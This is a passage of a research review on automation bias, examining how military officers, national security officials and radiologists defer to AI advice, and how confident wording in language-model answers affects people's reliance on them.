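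Extra detail could also make a difference in approval disappear by leading officers to approve more of the AI's targets, fewer of the human analysts' targets, or both. Approving more of the AI's targets would be an improvement only if those targets were genuine. The paper reports that the extra information promoted more thoughtful evaluation, which is encouraging, but a person can think carefully about three pieces of source data and still be misled if the data are out of date. And if everyone in the second experiment saw the source data and no one in the first did, the evidence for their effect comes from comparing two experiments. That is weaker than comparing randomly assigned groups within one experiment, because the participants or the timing might also have differed.

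According to the same reader of Schneier's blog, men approved more strikes than women, and participants who were politically conservative or felt more vengeful towards the adversary also approved more. Approval is therefore an imperfect measure of reliance on AI, because a vengeful officer may be using the AI's recommendation as permission for a strike she already wanted.

### Trust ratings by war college officers

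In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed senior officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges about how far they would trust military AI (Lushenko, 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). The United States draws many of its future generals and admirals from these colleges. Most of the officers surveyed were between 36 and 55 years old.

He used a conjoint experiment, a method for finding out which features of something matter most to people when many vary at once. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts "a new AI-enabled military technology against a peer adversary". Each officer then read nine descriptions of the technology and rated each one from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). A computer randomly varied nine features across the descriptions: the platform, the purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian deaths, soldiers saved, contribution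 to the mission, regulation, and which other country had adopted the technology. For example, one description might be of a very precise ground system that collected intelligence under partial human control and killed at most two civilians, and the next might be of a less precise aircraft that chose its own targets and killed more than 20.

Because the features vary independently, each level of precision appears with roughly the same mix of the other features. The difference between the average ratings of maximum-precision and moderate-precision systems therefore estimates how much precision itself affects the ratings. Lushenko converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so the original midpoint becomes .50 and a rating of 4 becomes .75.

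Average trust was .70 for maximum precision, .62 for substantial precision and .59 for moderate precision. It was .68 for systems that shared control with a person and .59 for fully autonomous ones. Civilian deaths mattered most. Systems with the most civilian deaths averaged .47, which was .31 lower than systems with no more than two, so the latter must have averaged about .78. The same subtraction gives the other approximate figures here:

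| Feature | Version officers trusted more | Version officers trusted less |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | None to two: about .78 | Highest number: .47 |
| Precision | Maximum: .70 | Moderate: .59 |
| Autonomy | Control shared with a person: .68 | Full autonomy: .59 |
| Regulation | International: .67 | None: about .58 |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection: .68 | Strikes: about .61 |

Every average in the table is above the midpoint except the one for the highest civilian deaths. Officers leaned towards trust even for fully autonomous systems, although their trust fell further when such a system carried out strikes. In *Trust but verify*, a commentary on the survey, Lushenko (2024) wrote that service members question the merits of teaming with machines. That was true of some officers, one of whom wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

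Lushenko argues that his results contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The results show that officers distinguish between systems when they read descriptions of them. But no officer received advice from an AI, so none had a chance to follow or reject it.

The descriptions also included information that officers would not have when making a real decision. An officer must choose whether to rely on a system before the casualties are known, and may have only the manufacturer's claims about its precision. The officers' preference for precise systems would protect them only if those claims were true. Some of the features that raised trust also do not bear directly on accuracy. International regulation, for example, may make a system more legitimate, but it does not by itself make an assessment of an adversary's intentions more likely to be right.

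Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the officers rated a technology that an army had adopted during an ongoing war, and its possible uses included strikes and relaying communications. He argues that senior officers probably apply the same standards at every level of war, partly because their job is to connect battlefield operations to strategy. However, he also cites research showing that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. If senior officers do too, a rating of .68 for a system that collects battlefield intelligence may not predict how they would treat an AI analyst advising a president. He suggests that researchers who doubt his assumption repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios.

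In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow examined the common assumption that cadets and other junior personnel will readily trust AI in future wars. Lushenko's later article cites their findings in support of his own, which are that service members accept some AI assistance but do not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely, and that they want the use of AI to comply with domestic and international law.

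He also describes a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues of senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. Their attitudes towards AI depended on much the same factors as the Americans' did, whether the decision was tactical, operational or strategic. This makes it less likely that the American results are peculiar to the US war colleges, but both studies are about attitudes, so the agreement doesn't strengthen the evidence about behaviour.

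### Shoot-or-hold decisions by Australian trainee officers

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recorded the decisions of 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect teammates on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 film clips, about 20 seconds long, a person of unknown allegiance appeared near the teammates, and the trainee either clicked the mouse to shoot or let the clip run out. The trainees' orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

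In some clips, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the others, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The clips had correct labels, wrong labels or no labels, so researchers could compare the decisions people made with each. The labels resembled those of object-recognition software, which draws a box around each thing it detects and names it.

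The labels made no statistically significant difference. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they saw and gave the labels little weight. They point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both tend to assume that soldiers will take its output into account, which may not always be true.

The trainees' own judgment was often poor, which makes the result less reassuring than it sounds. In the sharper footage of the cabin scene, the statistical estimates imply that trainees made the right decision about 93% of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person carried a camera, which means they shot at most of the people with cameras. Correct labels could have prevented many of those mistakes, but there is no sign that they did. If the trainees ignored the labels, they avoided being misled by the wrong ones but also lost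 the benefit of the right ones. In the sharper footage of the other scene, trainees were right about 95% of the time on average, so correct labels could hardly have helped.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the cabin scene, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, with a standard error of 0.21 on the log-odds scale. The estimates imply that trainees were right in about 70% of typical clips. The data are consistent with a rate of roughly 61% to 78% when the labels were correct, a difference of up to eight or nine points in either direction, which would matter to an army.

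The researchers had told the trainees that the labels could be wrong, and acknowledge that this may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. But the warning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the students in Skitka's flight simulator had also heard that their aid could give faulty instructions, and they followed 65% of the wrong ones. Those students had several things to watch, and the aid saved them from looking at the gauges. The Australian trainees had only one person to watch, who was in the crosshairs, so they had no reason to rely on the software.

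The study is therefore most relevant to a soldier who can see the target and least relevant to an official who cannot see the adversary. The official has no observations of her own to prefer over the AI analyst's report, only another report that a person wrote from intercepts and photographs she has not examined either.

### Whether fears of automation bias are unfounded

*Black Box Warfare* presents its findings as contrary to widespread fears of automation bias. Shereshevsky writes that he and his colleagues found no evidence of the bias in this context, but he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. He is right that legal and ethical scholars had often assumed, with very little evidence from military personnel, that officers would rubber-stamp an AI's targets. The Israeli results are good evidence against the strongest version of that assumption, that people trust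 a recommendation more simply because a machine produced it.

But officers can trust AI less than they trust people and still approve nearly everything it recommends. Consider two imaginary units that review targets from both sources, where some of the targets are genuine and others are mistakes:

| Share of strikes approved | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Human source, genuine target | 90% | 95% |
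| Human source, mistaken target | 20% | 95% |
| AI source, genuine target | 80% | 85% |
| AI source, mistaken target | 10% | 85% |

Both units approve AI-supplied targets ten percentage points less often than human-supplied ones, so comparing approval rates by source would show the same aversion to AI in each. But Unit A rejects 90% of the AI's mistaken targets, while Unit B rejects only 15% and cannot tell mistaken targets from genuine ones, whether the AI or a human supplied them. Researchers can distinguish the units only with an experiment that records which targets are mistaken.

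For this reason, the Israeli experiments do not refute the press reports that officers approved Lavender's recommendations in about 20 seconds. An officer who would have preferred a human source could still approve an AI's target that quickly, particularly if every target on her list came from an AI. The reports are in dispute, since the Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources (Fortune, 2024).

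Officers who are wary of AI-generated targets may still approve more strikes, because an AI system can recommend far more targets than a human team. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human team that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day, or 18,250 in a year. Suppose that officers approve 90% of the human team's targets but only 45% of the AI's. They would approve 90 strikes from the human team and about 8,200 from the AI. If one approved target in 20 was a mistake in both cases, there would be four or five mistaken strikes from the human team and about 410 from the AI. Shereshevsky makes a different argument, that even lawful strikes could become far more destructive at this scale.

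Working at such a pace would also change how officers make each decision. A survey respondent judges a handful of scenarios, rested and undisturbed, and has no history with the system. An officer who reviews 50 targets a day is likely to be tired and may have seen the AI be right for months. In other fields, people check a system less after it has been right for a long time. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a think-tank analysis, argues that these systems speed up decisions and produce recommendations that are hard to verify independently under time pressure. Lushenko says his survey does not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis. The Australian trainees did have a time limit when judging the clips, but they had to make only 12 decisions.

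Command pressure is even harder to reproduce in a survey. A participant who declines to approve a strike disappoints no one, whereas an officer in a war may have a commander who wants more targets by the evening, and she may have to justify every rejection but no approvals. Participants may also give the answer they think a responsible officer should give. One reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the Israeli personnel would have behaved the same way if researchers had not been studying them. Lushenko notes that pressure to conform is likely to be strong in the military, where leaders set the norms for adopting AI. Participants in 2023 may have felt expected to insist on human control, while officers whose commander is enthusiastic about AI may feel expected to use the system.

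These conditions might not push every officer towards deference. One who had seen the AI make a terrible mistake might reject its advice for months, and real civilian deaths might make her more careful than imaginary ones would. The studies therefore do not establish how common automation bias is in real targeting.

Researchers could use the Israeli replica to measure that rate. They could plant mistakes in some target files, include in each flawed file a document that exposed the mistake, and attribute half the files to AI and half to human analysts. Officers would review hundreds of files over several weeks, and some officers would be ordered to clear each day's list by evening. The main result would be the share of mistaken targets attributed to AI that officers approved, and the replica's log would record whether they had opened the document first.

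## When professional experience lowers or raises deference

The people who would handle a real crisis have far more experience than cadets or trainee officers. In most experiments that compare novices with experienced professionals, the professionals deferred less, so they avoided some wrong advice but also rejected some good advice. But "experience" can mean knowledge of the subject, knowledge of AI, practice with the system, or seniority, and few officials have all four. An official who has to judge whether a neighbouring state will attack may hold a senior post and have studied that state's army for 20 years, but know little about AI and have never used the system advising her.

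### How each kind of experience could change deference

An official who knows the subject can partly check an AI report. If she knows that the neighbour's army never attacks without first moving its fuel forward, she can notice that a report predicting an attack mentions no fuel movements. Her knowledge also makes her more confident in her own judgment, which may lead her to discount reports she can't check. Both checking and self-confidence lead her to reject a wrong report, but only checking helps her recognise a correct one. An experiment that gives people only wrong advice therefore can't distinguish experts who spot the mistake from experts who ignore all advice.

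Knowledge of AI could help a decision-maker recognise when the system is likely to fail, for instance in a crisis unlike anything in its data. It could also make her overestimate her understanding of the system. In the nine-country aircraft survey, respondents with more AI background switched their answers more often, up to a point after which switching levelled off or fell, and AI background did not explain why cadets made fewer errors than civilians.

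Experience with a particular AI system affects deference because people remember the system's errors. An official who once saw the AI analyst mistake an exercise for a mobilisation can doubt its next mobilisation report and still trust its vehicle counts. If she has seen no errors, experience may make her defer more, since people check less after a long run of correct answers. In intelligence work, she may remember no errors because nobody found out whether the assessments were right.

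Even in ordinary forecasting, seeing errors has different effects in different studies. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it err, but Logg and colleagues cite an experiment by Dijkstra in which people still favoured a computer's advice after seeing its mistakes. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, note that learning the outcomes moved people towards human forecasts in some studies and towards algorithmic ones in others. The studies used different tasks, and some asked people to choose a forecaster while others gave them advice and measured how much it changed their answers. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

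Senior officials usually work further from the raw data. A junior analyst can open the intercepts behind an AI assessment of a neighbouring state, while a minister may see one page that several people have already approved. The minister may know more about that state than the analyst does and still be less able to catch a mistake. But she can reject the assessment without justifying herself to a superior.

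### Security professionals and forecasting advice

In their last experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 people recruited online. Most of the professionals worked for the government or its contractors. Everyone answered four questions before and after reading advice, which the researchers again attributed to either an algorithm or other people.

Logg and colleagues scored the three forecasts with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. On their scale, 0 is a perfect forecast, 2 is the worst possible, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.5.

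| Question | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the person in this photograph weigh? | 163 pounds | 164 pounds | Not scored |
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016? | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| Will a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
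| Will Britain formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017? | 54% | Yes, in March | 0.42 |

The professionals gave the advice a weight of less than 0.3, below the 0.30 to 0.35 that earlier studies typically found. The online participants gave it more weight, particularly when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The professionals did not share this preference for algorithms, but they heavily discounted advice from both people and algorithms, so the experiment does not show that they disliked algorithms in particular. Logg and colleagues cite a similar result from law, in which experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did.

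This reluctance made the professionals' forecasts somewhat less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice supposedly came from people, but the online participants did better when it supposedly came from an algorithm, because they moved further toward it. However, this conclusion rests on only three events, and the advice's average score of 0.68 was worse than the 0.5 that anyone could have got by answering 50% every time. If Tesla had delivered 3,771 more cars, the advice on Tesla's deliveries would have scored 1.28 instead of 0.08, and the professionals' reluctance to follow it might have looked like expert judgment.

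It is also unclear which kind of experience made the professionals resistant. They were older than the online participants, and 67 of the 70 were men. Logg and colleagues expected them to feel more expert only on the two geopolitical questions, but the main statistical test combines all four questions. Knowledge of national security might justify ignoring advice about sanctions, but not about a stranger's weight. Advice from any source also had less influence on participants who were more certain that they knew what an algorithm was. That may reflect knowledge of algorithms or just general self-confidence.

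An earlier experiment in the same paper shows the effect of self-confidence more clearly. Logg and colleagues had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose a statistical model's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. The remaining third chose their own estimate, although participants on average rated the model as more accurate.

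People's stated preferences for human or algorithmic advice may be a poor guide to how they will use it. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, and in a second study they preferred a combination of human and algorithmic advice on both topics. None of these preferences affected how persuasive they found the advice. They responded mainly to how far it was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them. In two later experiments, reported in *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), people had to choose an adviser before getting any advice. They tended to choose the combination when it was available, but revised their forecasts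 in much the same way whichever adviser they had chosen.

An official who says she would never trust an AI about politics may therefore still raise her estimate from 20% to 45% when an AI tells her 70%. Himmelstein and Budescu's results differ from those of Logg and colleagues, whose online participants responded to the label. Perhaps a label matters less when people can see how confident the adviser is. Similarly, the source of a target stopped mattering to Israeli officers once they had more detail.

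### Overconfidence among officials

Self-confidence is a sound reason to discount advice if it matches a person's accuracy. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) shows that national security officials' confidence usually does not match their accuracy. Friedman collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, at four institutions including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. Each person estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

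Statements that the officials considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. This overconfidence appeared in all 19 groups, among both soldiers and civilians, and 96% of participants would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer. The officials were roughly as overconfident as members of the public who took one of the same surveys, so their careers had apparently not taught them how far to trust their own judgment.

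The officials were also too inclined to believe whatever statement they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs of questions they added up to 110%.

Some officials, chosen at random, first spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution, but they would still have scored better, at 0.250, by answering 50% every time. These were quick survey answers, and officials presumably take more care over real decisions, though Friedman argues that first impressions influence those too.

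Overconfidence could make an official resist an AI that disagrees with her and accept one that agrees too quickly. Suppose she is 90% sure of a yes-or-no judgment, but such judgments of hers are right only 57% of the time, like those in Friedman's survey. An AI analyst that is right 80% of the time then gives its own answer. If the two make their mistakes independently, probability theory gives these results:

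| | Chance she is right, as she sees it | Actual chance she is right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agrees | 97% | 84% |
| The AI disagrees | 69% | 25% |

When the AI disagrees, she keeps her answer even though the AI is three times as likely as she is to be right. When it agrees, she thinks the chance of a mistake is 3%, when it is about 16%. She therefore sees little reason to check whether they are both wrong. A tendency to believe whatever she is asked about could make this worse. If she is asked whether the neighbour will attack, her own estimate may already be too high, and an alarming report will seem to confirm it.

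Real agreement is probably weaker evidence than the table suggests, because people and AI systems tend to find the same cases hard. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them. Without help, the pathologists had been wrong in at least 81 of those 120 cases (68%), compared with at most 18% of all cases. With help, they made the same mistake as the AI 93 times, but they had changed a right answer in only 12 of those cases and had already been wrong in the other 81.

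No study described here tests the whole argument about overconfidence. Friedman's officials had no AI adviser, and Logg and colleagues did not measure whether their professionals were overconfident. Some related evidence comes from medicine, where Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap between its information and their own, according to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026). Giving the predictions too little weight fits the prediction that experts resist disagreement, and ignoring the overlap would lead them to read too much into agreement.

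In the same data, however, radiologists with extreme initial beliefs changed their estimates more than those with moderate beliefs when the AI was fairly certain and contradicted them. This does not necessarily mean they gave the advice more weight, because someone who starts at 5% has much more room to move toward 90% than someone who starts at 50%. Extreme beliefs are also not necessarily overconfident.

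*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a further analysis of the experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells, found that more experienced and self-assured experts relied on the AI less. Yet experts relied on it more when they felt more confident during the AI-assisted decision. General self-assurance may lower reliance while confidence in a particular answer raises it, or following the AI may have made the experts more confident. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to measure each official's overconfidence before randomly assigning AI advice that agreed or disagreed with the official.

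### Experts misled by AI in medicine

Radiology is a useful comparison because radiologists, like intelligence analysts, search images for something rare and serious. Researchers can also establish the correct reading of an image, deliberately give radiologists wrong advice, and compare specialists with beginners.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared how accurately 27 radiologists read mammograms when given correct and wrong AI suggestions. Accuracy was lower with wrong suggestions by about 60 percentage points for inexperienced readers, 57 for moderately experienced readers and 37 for very experienced ones. Moderate experience therefore gave almost no protection, while long experience gave some.

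AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a similar test that Pesapane and colleagues ran with six breast radiologists. They changed 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category, which kept them plausible. When the radiologists saw the advice before making their own decision, the least experienced pair followed it in 41.7% of the altered cases and the most experienced pair in 30.0%. Each pair made about 60 such decisions, so the gap is about seven decisions in a comparison of four people.

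*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, found that wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The radiographers also trusted AI less, and the paper suggests that this may have made them more likely to keep their first decision. If so, they might have resisted correct advice too.

The clearest sign of protection comes from Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark. The table gives the share of the falsely marked sites where readers were certain that there was no aneurysm:

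| Readers (three in each group) | Without AI | With the AI's false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with a year or less in neuroradiology | 63% | 23% |
| Board-certified radiologists | 60% | 47% |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 63% | 63% |

The specialists were no better than the residents at dismissing these sites without AI, but the AI's false marks did not sway them. The AI also helped the residents more, raising the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%, while the specialists already found 94% on their own. Deferring thus enabled the residents to find aneurysms they would have missed, a benefit an evaluator would overlook by concluding from the false alarms alone that they should defer less.

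Specialists may be much less resistant when an AI misses something. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten British mammogram readers, half of whom had at least 14 years' experience. The readers assessed the same 60 cases twice, first alone and then six weeks later with a commercial AI. Among cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the median share they found fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. But they correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, up from 21% alone.

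Eye-tracking offers a possible explanation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked slightly less often, and for slightly less time, at the cancers the AI had missed. A specialist can examine a spot the AI marks and use her knowledge to dismiss it, but when the AI marks nothing, she has no particular place to apply that knowledge. Kim and colleagues designed their experiment around false marks, so it could not reveal this weakness, but even their specialists read scans 23% faster with the AI. Many of their readers assumed that its makers had designed it to miss very little, and worried little about what it might miss.

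Taib and colleagues found that long experience does not prevent omission errors, but their study included no inexperienced readers, so it cannot show whether experience reduces them. An official who has studied the neighbouring army for 20 years may therefore recognise that an AI report has wrongly predicted an attack, yet still overlook preparations that another report leaves out.

Doctors' earlier experience of AI tools seems to matter less than their medical experience. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared 78 clinicians who had used a clinical decision-support tool before with 181 who had not. Working with the AI lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points among those who had used such a tool and by 12 among those who had not. The groups differed more when the system withheld predictions it was unsure of. Clinicians who were new to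 such tools then missed conditions 13 percentage points more often than they did alone, compared with 2 points for those who had used one. This suggests that people may learn from using these tools that a withheld prediction doesn't mean the condition is absent. But the clinicians were not randomly assigned to the two groups. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a small mammography study, also found no significant difference in errors between radiologists with much and little experience of AI or older detection software.

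Wrong advice from a person can do similar damage. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy under either label. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow bad advice, just as the security professionals' resistance was a general reluctance to take advice.

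The medical percentages should not be applied directly to officials, because the groups were small and the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. *Augmentation or erosion?* also notes that Dratsch and colleagues tested a simulated product. The direction of the results is more informative. Experience reduced the harm from wrong advice in four studies, though all four used images that the experts could examine for themselves.

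Experts may also follow advice they do not believe. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that the legal risk would make them feel compelled to order a follow-up examination for a finding the AI marked, even if they doubted it. An official could likewise raise the alert level because she fears having to explain to an inquiry why she ignored the AI. This would not be deference as defined here, because her judgment would not have changed.

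### Experience when AI is the threat

Christopher Whyte has studied how security professionals respond to AI in a crisis, but his best-known result concerns AI as a threat rather than an adviser. According to the VCU Wilder School, where he works, almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals took part in a simulation in which a foreign government interfered in their country's election. Some faced human hackers, some faced hackers assisted by AI, and some read that an AI program had planned and run the attack.

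Participants who faced the AI-run attack doubted their training, hesitated and asked for more intelligence. Experience and education affected how professionals responded to the AI-assisted hackers, but not how they responded to the AI-run attack. A small group who believed that AI would eventually replace their profession entirely acted without restraint and against their training. Whyte did not assign that belief at random, so something else about these people may explain their recklessness.

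The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Machine Problem* describes the milder condition as AI aiding human analysis, which could suggest that the participants received AI advice. In the university's account, the AI helped the hackers. If the university is right, the apparent conflict with Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg largely disappears, since the experts in their study reacted to AI that worked for the experts' own side. The two descriptions also differ on the sample, which came from the United States alone according to the abstract and from four countries according to the university.

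Another of Whyte's articles, *Bolts from the blue*, deals more directly with AI advice. The VCU Wilder School's summary describes two simulations in which military and policy professionals worked with no AI, an AI decision-support tool, or an AI with authority to make decisions. They behaved much as usual with the support tool, but hesitated and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge. Whyte argues that earlier exposure to a technology does not remove this hesitation, because people remain unsure what the system can do, who is in command and who is morally responsible. However, hesitation does not measure deference, because an official who asks for more intelligence may be checking the AI's assessment or may only be delaying acceptance of it.

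### Conditions for higher and lower deference

Experiments have tested some of the ways in which experience could affect deference, mostly outside national security. The other entries here are predictions:

| Experience and situation | Effect on deference | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the subject and can examine what the AI has flagged | Lowers deference to wrong advice, though often not to zero | Tested in medicine, in small groups |
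| Knows the subject, but the AI has flagged nothing | Does not reliably prevent omission errors | Tested in ten experienced readers, without novices for comparison |
| Works in national security and receives a forecast that is hard to check | Lowers use of human and AI advice alike | Tested in 70 professionals |
| Is overconfident and the AI disagrees | Should lower deference | Not tested directly |
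| Is overconfident and the AI agrees | Should lead to acceptance with less checking | Not tested directly |
| Knows more about AI in general | May raise switching at first; no clear effect on errors | Tested by comparing people, not by teaching them |
| Has used other AI tools | Lowers harm from the AI slightly or not at all | Tested in medicine by comparing people |
| Has used this system and seen almost no errors | Raises deference by reducing checks | Supported by laboratory studies, not tested in senior officials |
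| Has used this system and remembers its errors | Lowers or raises deference, depending on the task | Tested in forecasting, not in national security |
| Is senior and sees only a summary | Should make wrong advice harder to detect | Not tested |
| Is senior and free to overrule the staff | Should lower deference | Not tested |

The gap at the bottom of the table matters because promotion changes several kinds of experience at once. A satellite analyst who becomes defence minister keeps much of her knowledge of the neighbouring army, but she stops examining photographs and may never use the AI analyst herself. In her old job, she could have opened the image behind a doubtful report, as the neuroradiologists did with the scans. As minister, she has to decide from a summary, though she may be just as confident in her judgment.

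## How confident wording and explanations change reliance on language models

A minister who decides from a summary depends heavily on its wording, and language models can now write such summaries. In the aircraft task the advice was a single line, and the Australian trainees saw only labels on a film clip. An AI analyst built on a language model also gives reasons and answers questions, and its prose may be just as fluent when its judgment is wrong. A reader can check the reasons, but she can also find them so convincing that she accepts the judgment without checking.

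Most experiments on confident wording and explanations from language models have tested members of the public on questions with known answers. They usually did not record people's answers before showing them the model's, so they measured how often final answers matched the model's, not how often people changed their answers. When researchers randomly vary the wording, they can still measure its effect by comparing how often people agree with the model under each version.

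### Judging accuracy from the text alone

A language model assigns probabilities to the words it might write next, and researchers can use these to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared such estimates for GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o with the judgments of 301 participants. Each participant read answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each was correct.

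In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, but participants' estimates were higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%. Participants who thought they knew the subject well did no better.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A reader who expected more may have been correct about the models' usual performance. Readers' failure to tell right answers from wrong ones is more worrying, because knowing a model's average accuracy would not fix it.

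A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the barest version gave no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". The longer the explanation, the more confident readers were that the answer was right. But longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. An official may therefore feel surer of a three-page assessment than of a one-page one because it is longer.

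Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models may write this overconfident prose because companies tune them on the responses people prefer, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. They also suggest that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. In either case, an explanation is an argument for the answer and may not describe how the model reached it.

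### Whether expressed uncertainty makes people reject wrong answers

People respond strongly to a model's hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable*, an experiment with simulated trivia answers, recorded how often people relied on an answer that began with each of many phrases. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports these rates among others:

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
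|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The rates are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses to each phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may mean little. The difference between the first and last rows is far too large to be due to chance. But the experiment did not use real model output, so it can't show whether people were right to reject the hedged answers.

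Whether hedging helps readers depends on which assessments the AI hedges. Suppose an AI analyst writes 100 assessments, of which 75 are right, and hedges on 20. If 12 of those 20 are wrong, a reader who ignores every hedged assessment avoids 12 mistakes and loses eight correct judgments. If the AI hedges at random, the same reader avoids, on average, five mistakes and loses 15 correct judgments.

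Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges with 404 people who answered medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and answered more questions correctly, though they still accepted some of the AI's wrong answers. Hedges that expressed the uncertainty impersonally had a weaker effect.

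Steyvers and colleagues also examined the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal probability. They kept only the judgments in which a reader had happened to see "not sure" when that probability was low, "somewhat sure" when it was moderate and "sure" when it was high. Readers' estimates of the model's accuracy improved, but their own answers did not, mostly because they lacked the knowledge to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose a different answer from the model's 18% of the time. They were right in 33% of those cases, while the model would have been right in 39%.

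Officials have options that these participants lacked. An official who doubts an AI assessment can delay a decision or request new satellite images, so an accurate warning could help her even if she has no better estimate of her own.

Showing a model's uncertainty as a number may help users less than having the model say "I'm not sure". In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical answers from a language model, four right and four wrong. Some saw the answers alone, while others also saw the model's uncertainty as one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of its reasoning, or shading on individual words. People shown the single score agreed with wrong answers 55% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw the answers alone, and with right answers 77% of the time, compared with 83%. Both differences were for the worse,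 but they were small enough to be due to chance.

The quality of the score, which the model produced when asked, may explain this result. Villavicencio and colleagues note that such estimates are often too confident even when the answer is wrong. A later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), found that models' reported confidence reflects how committed they are to an answer more than whether it is right. If an AI analyst writes that it is 90% confident, that figure needs testing against the AI's record, just as a human analyst's would.

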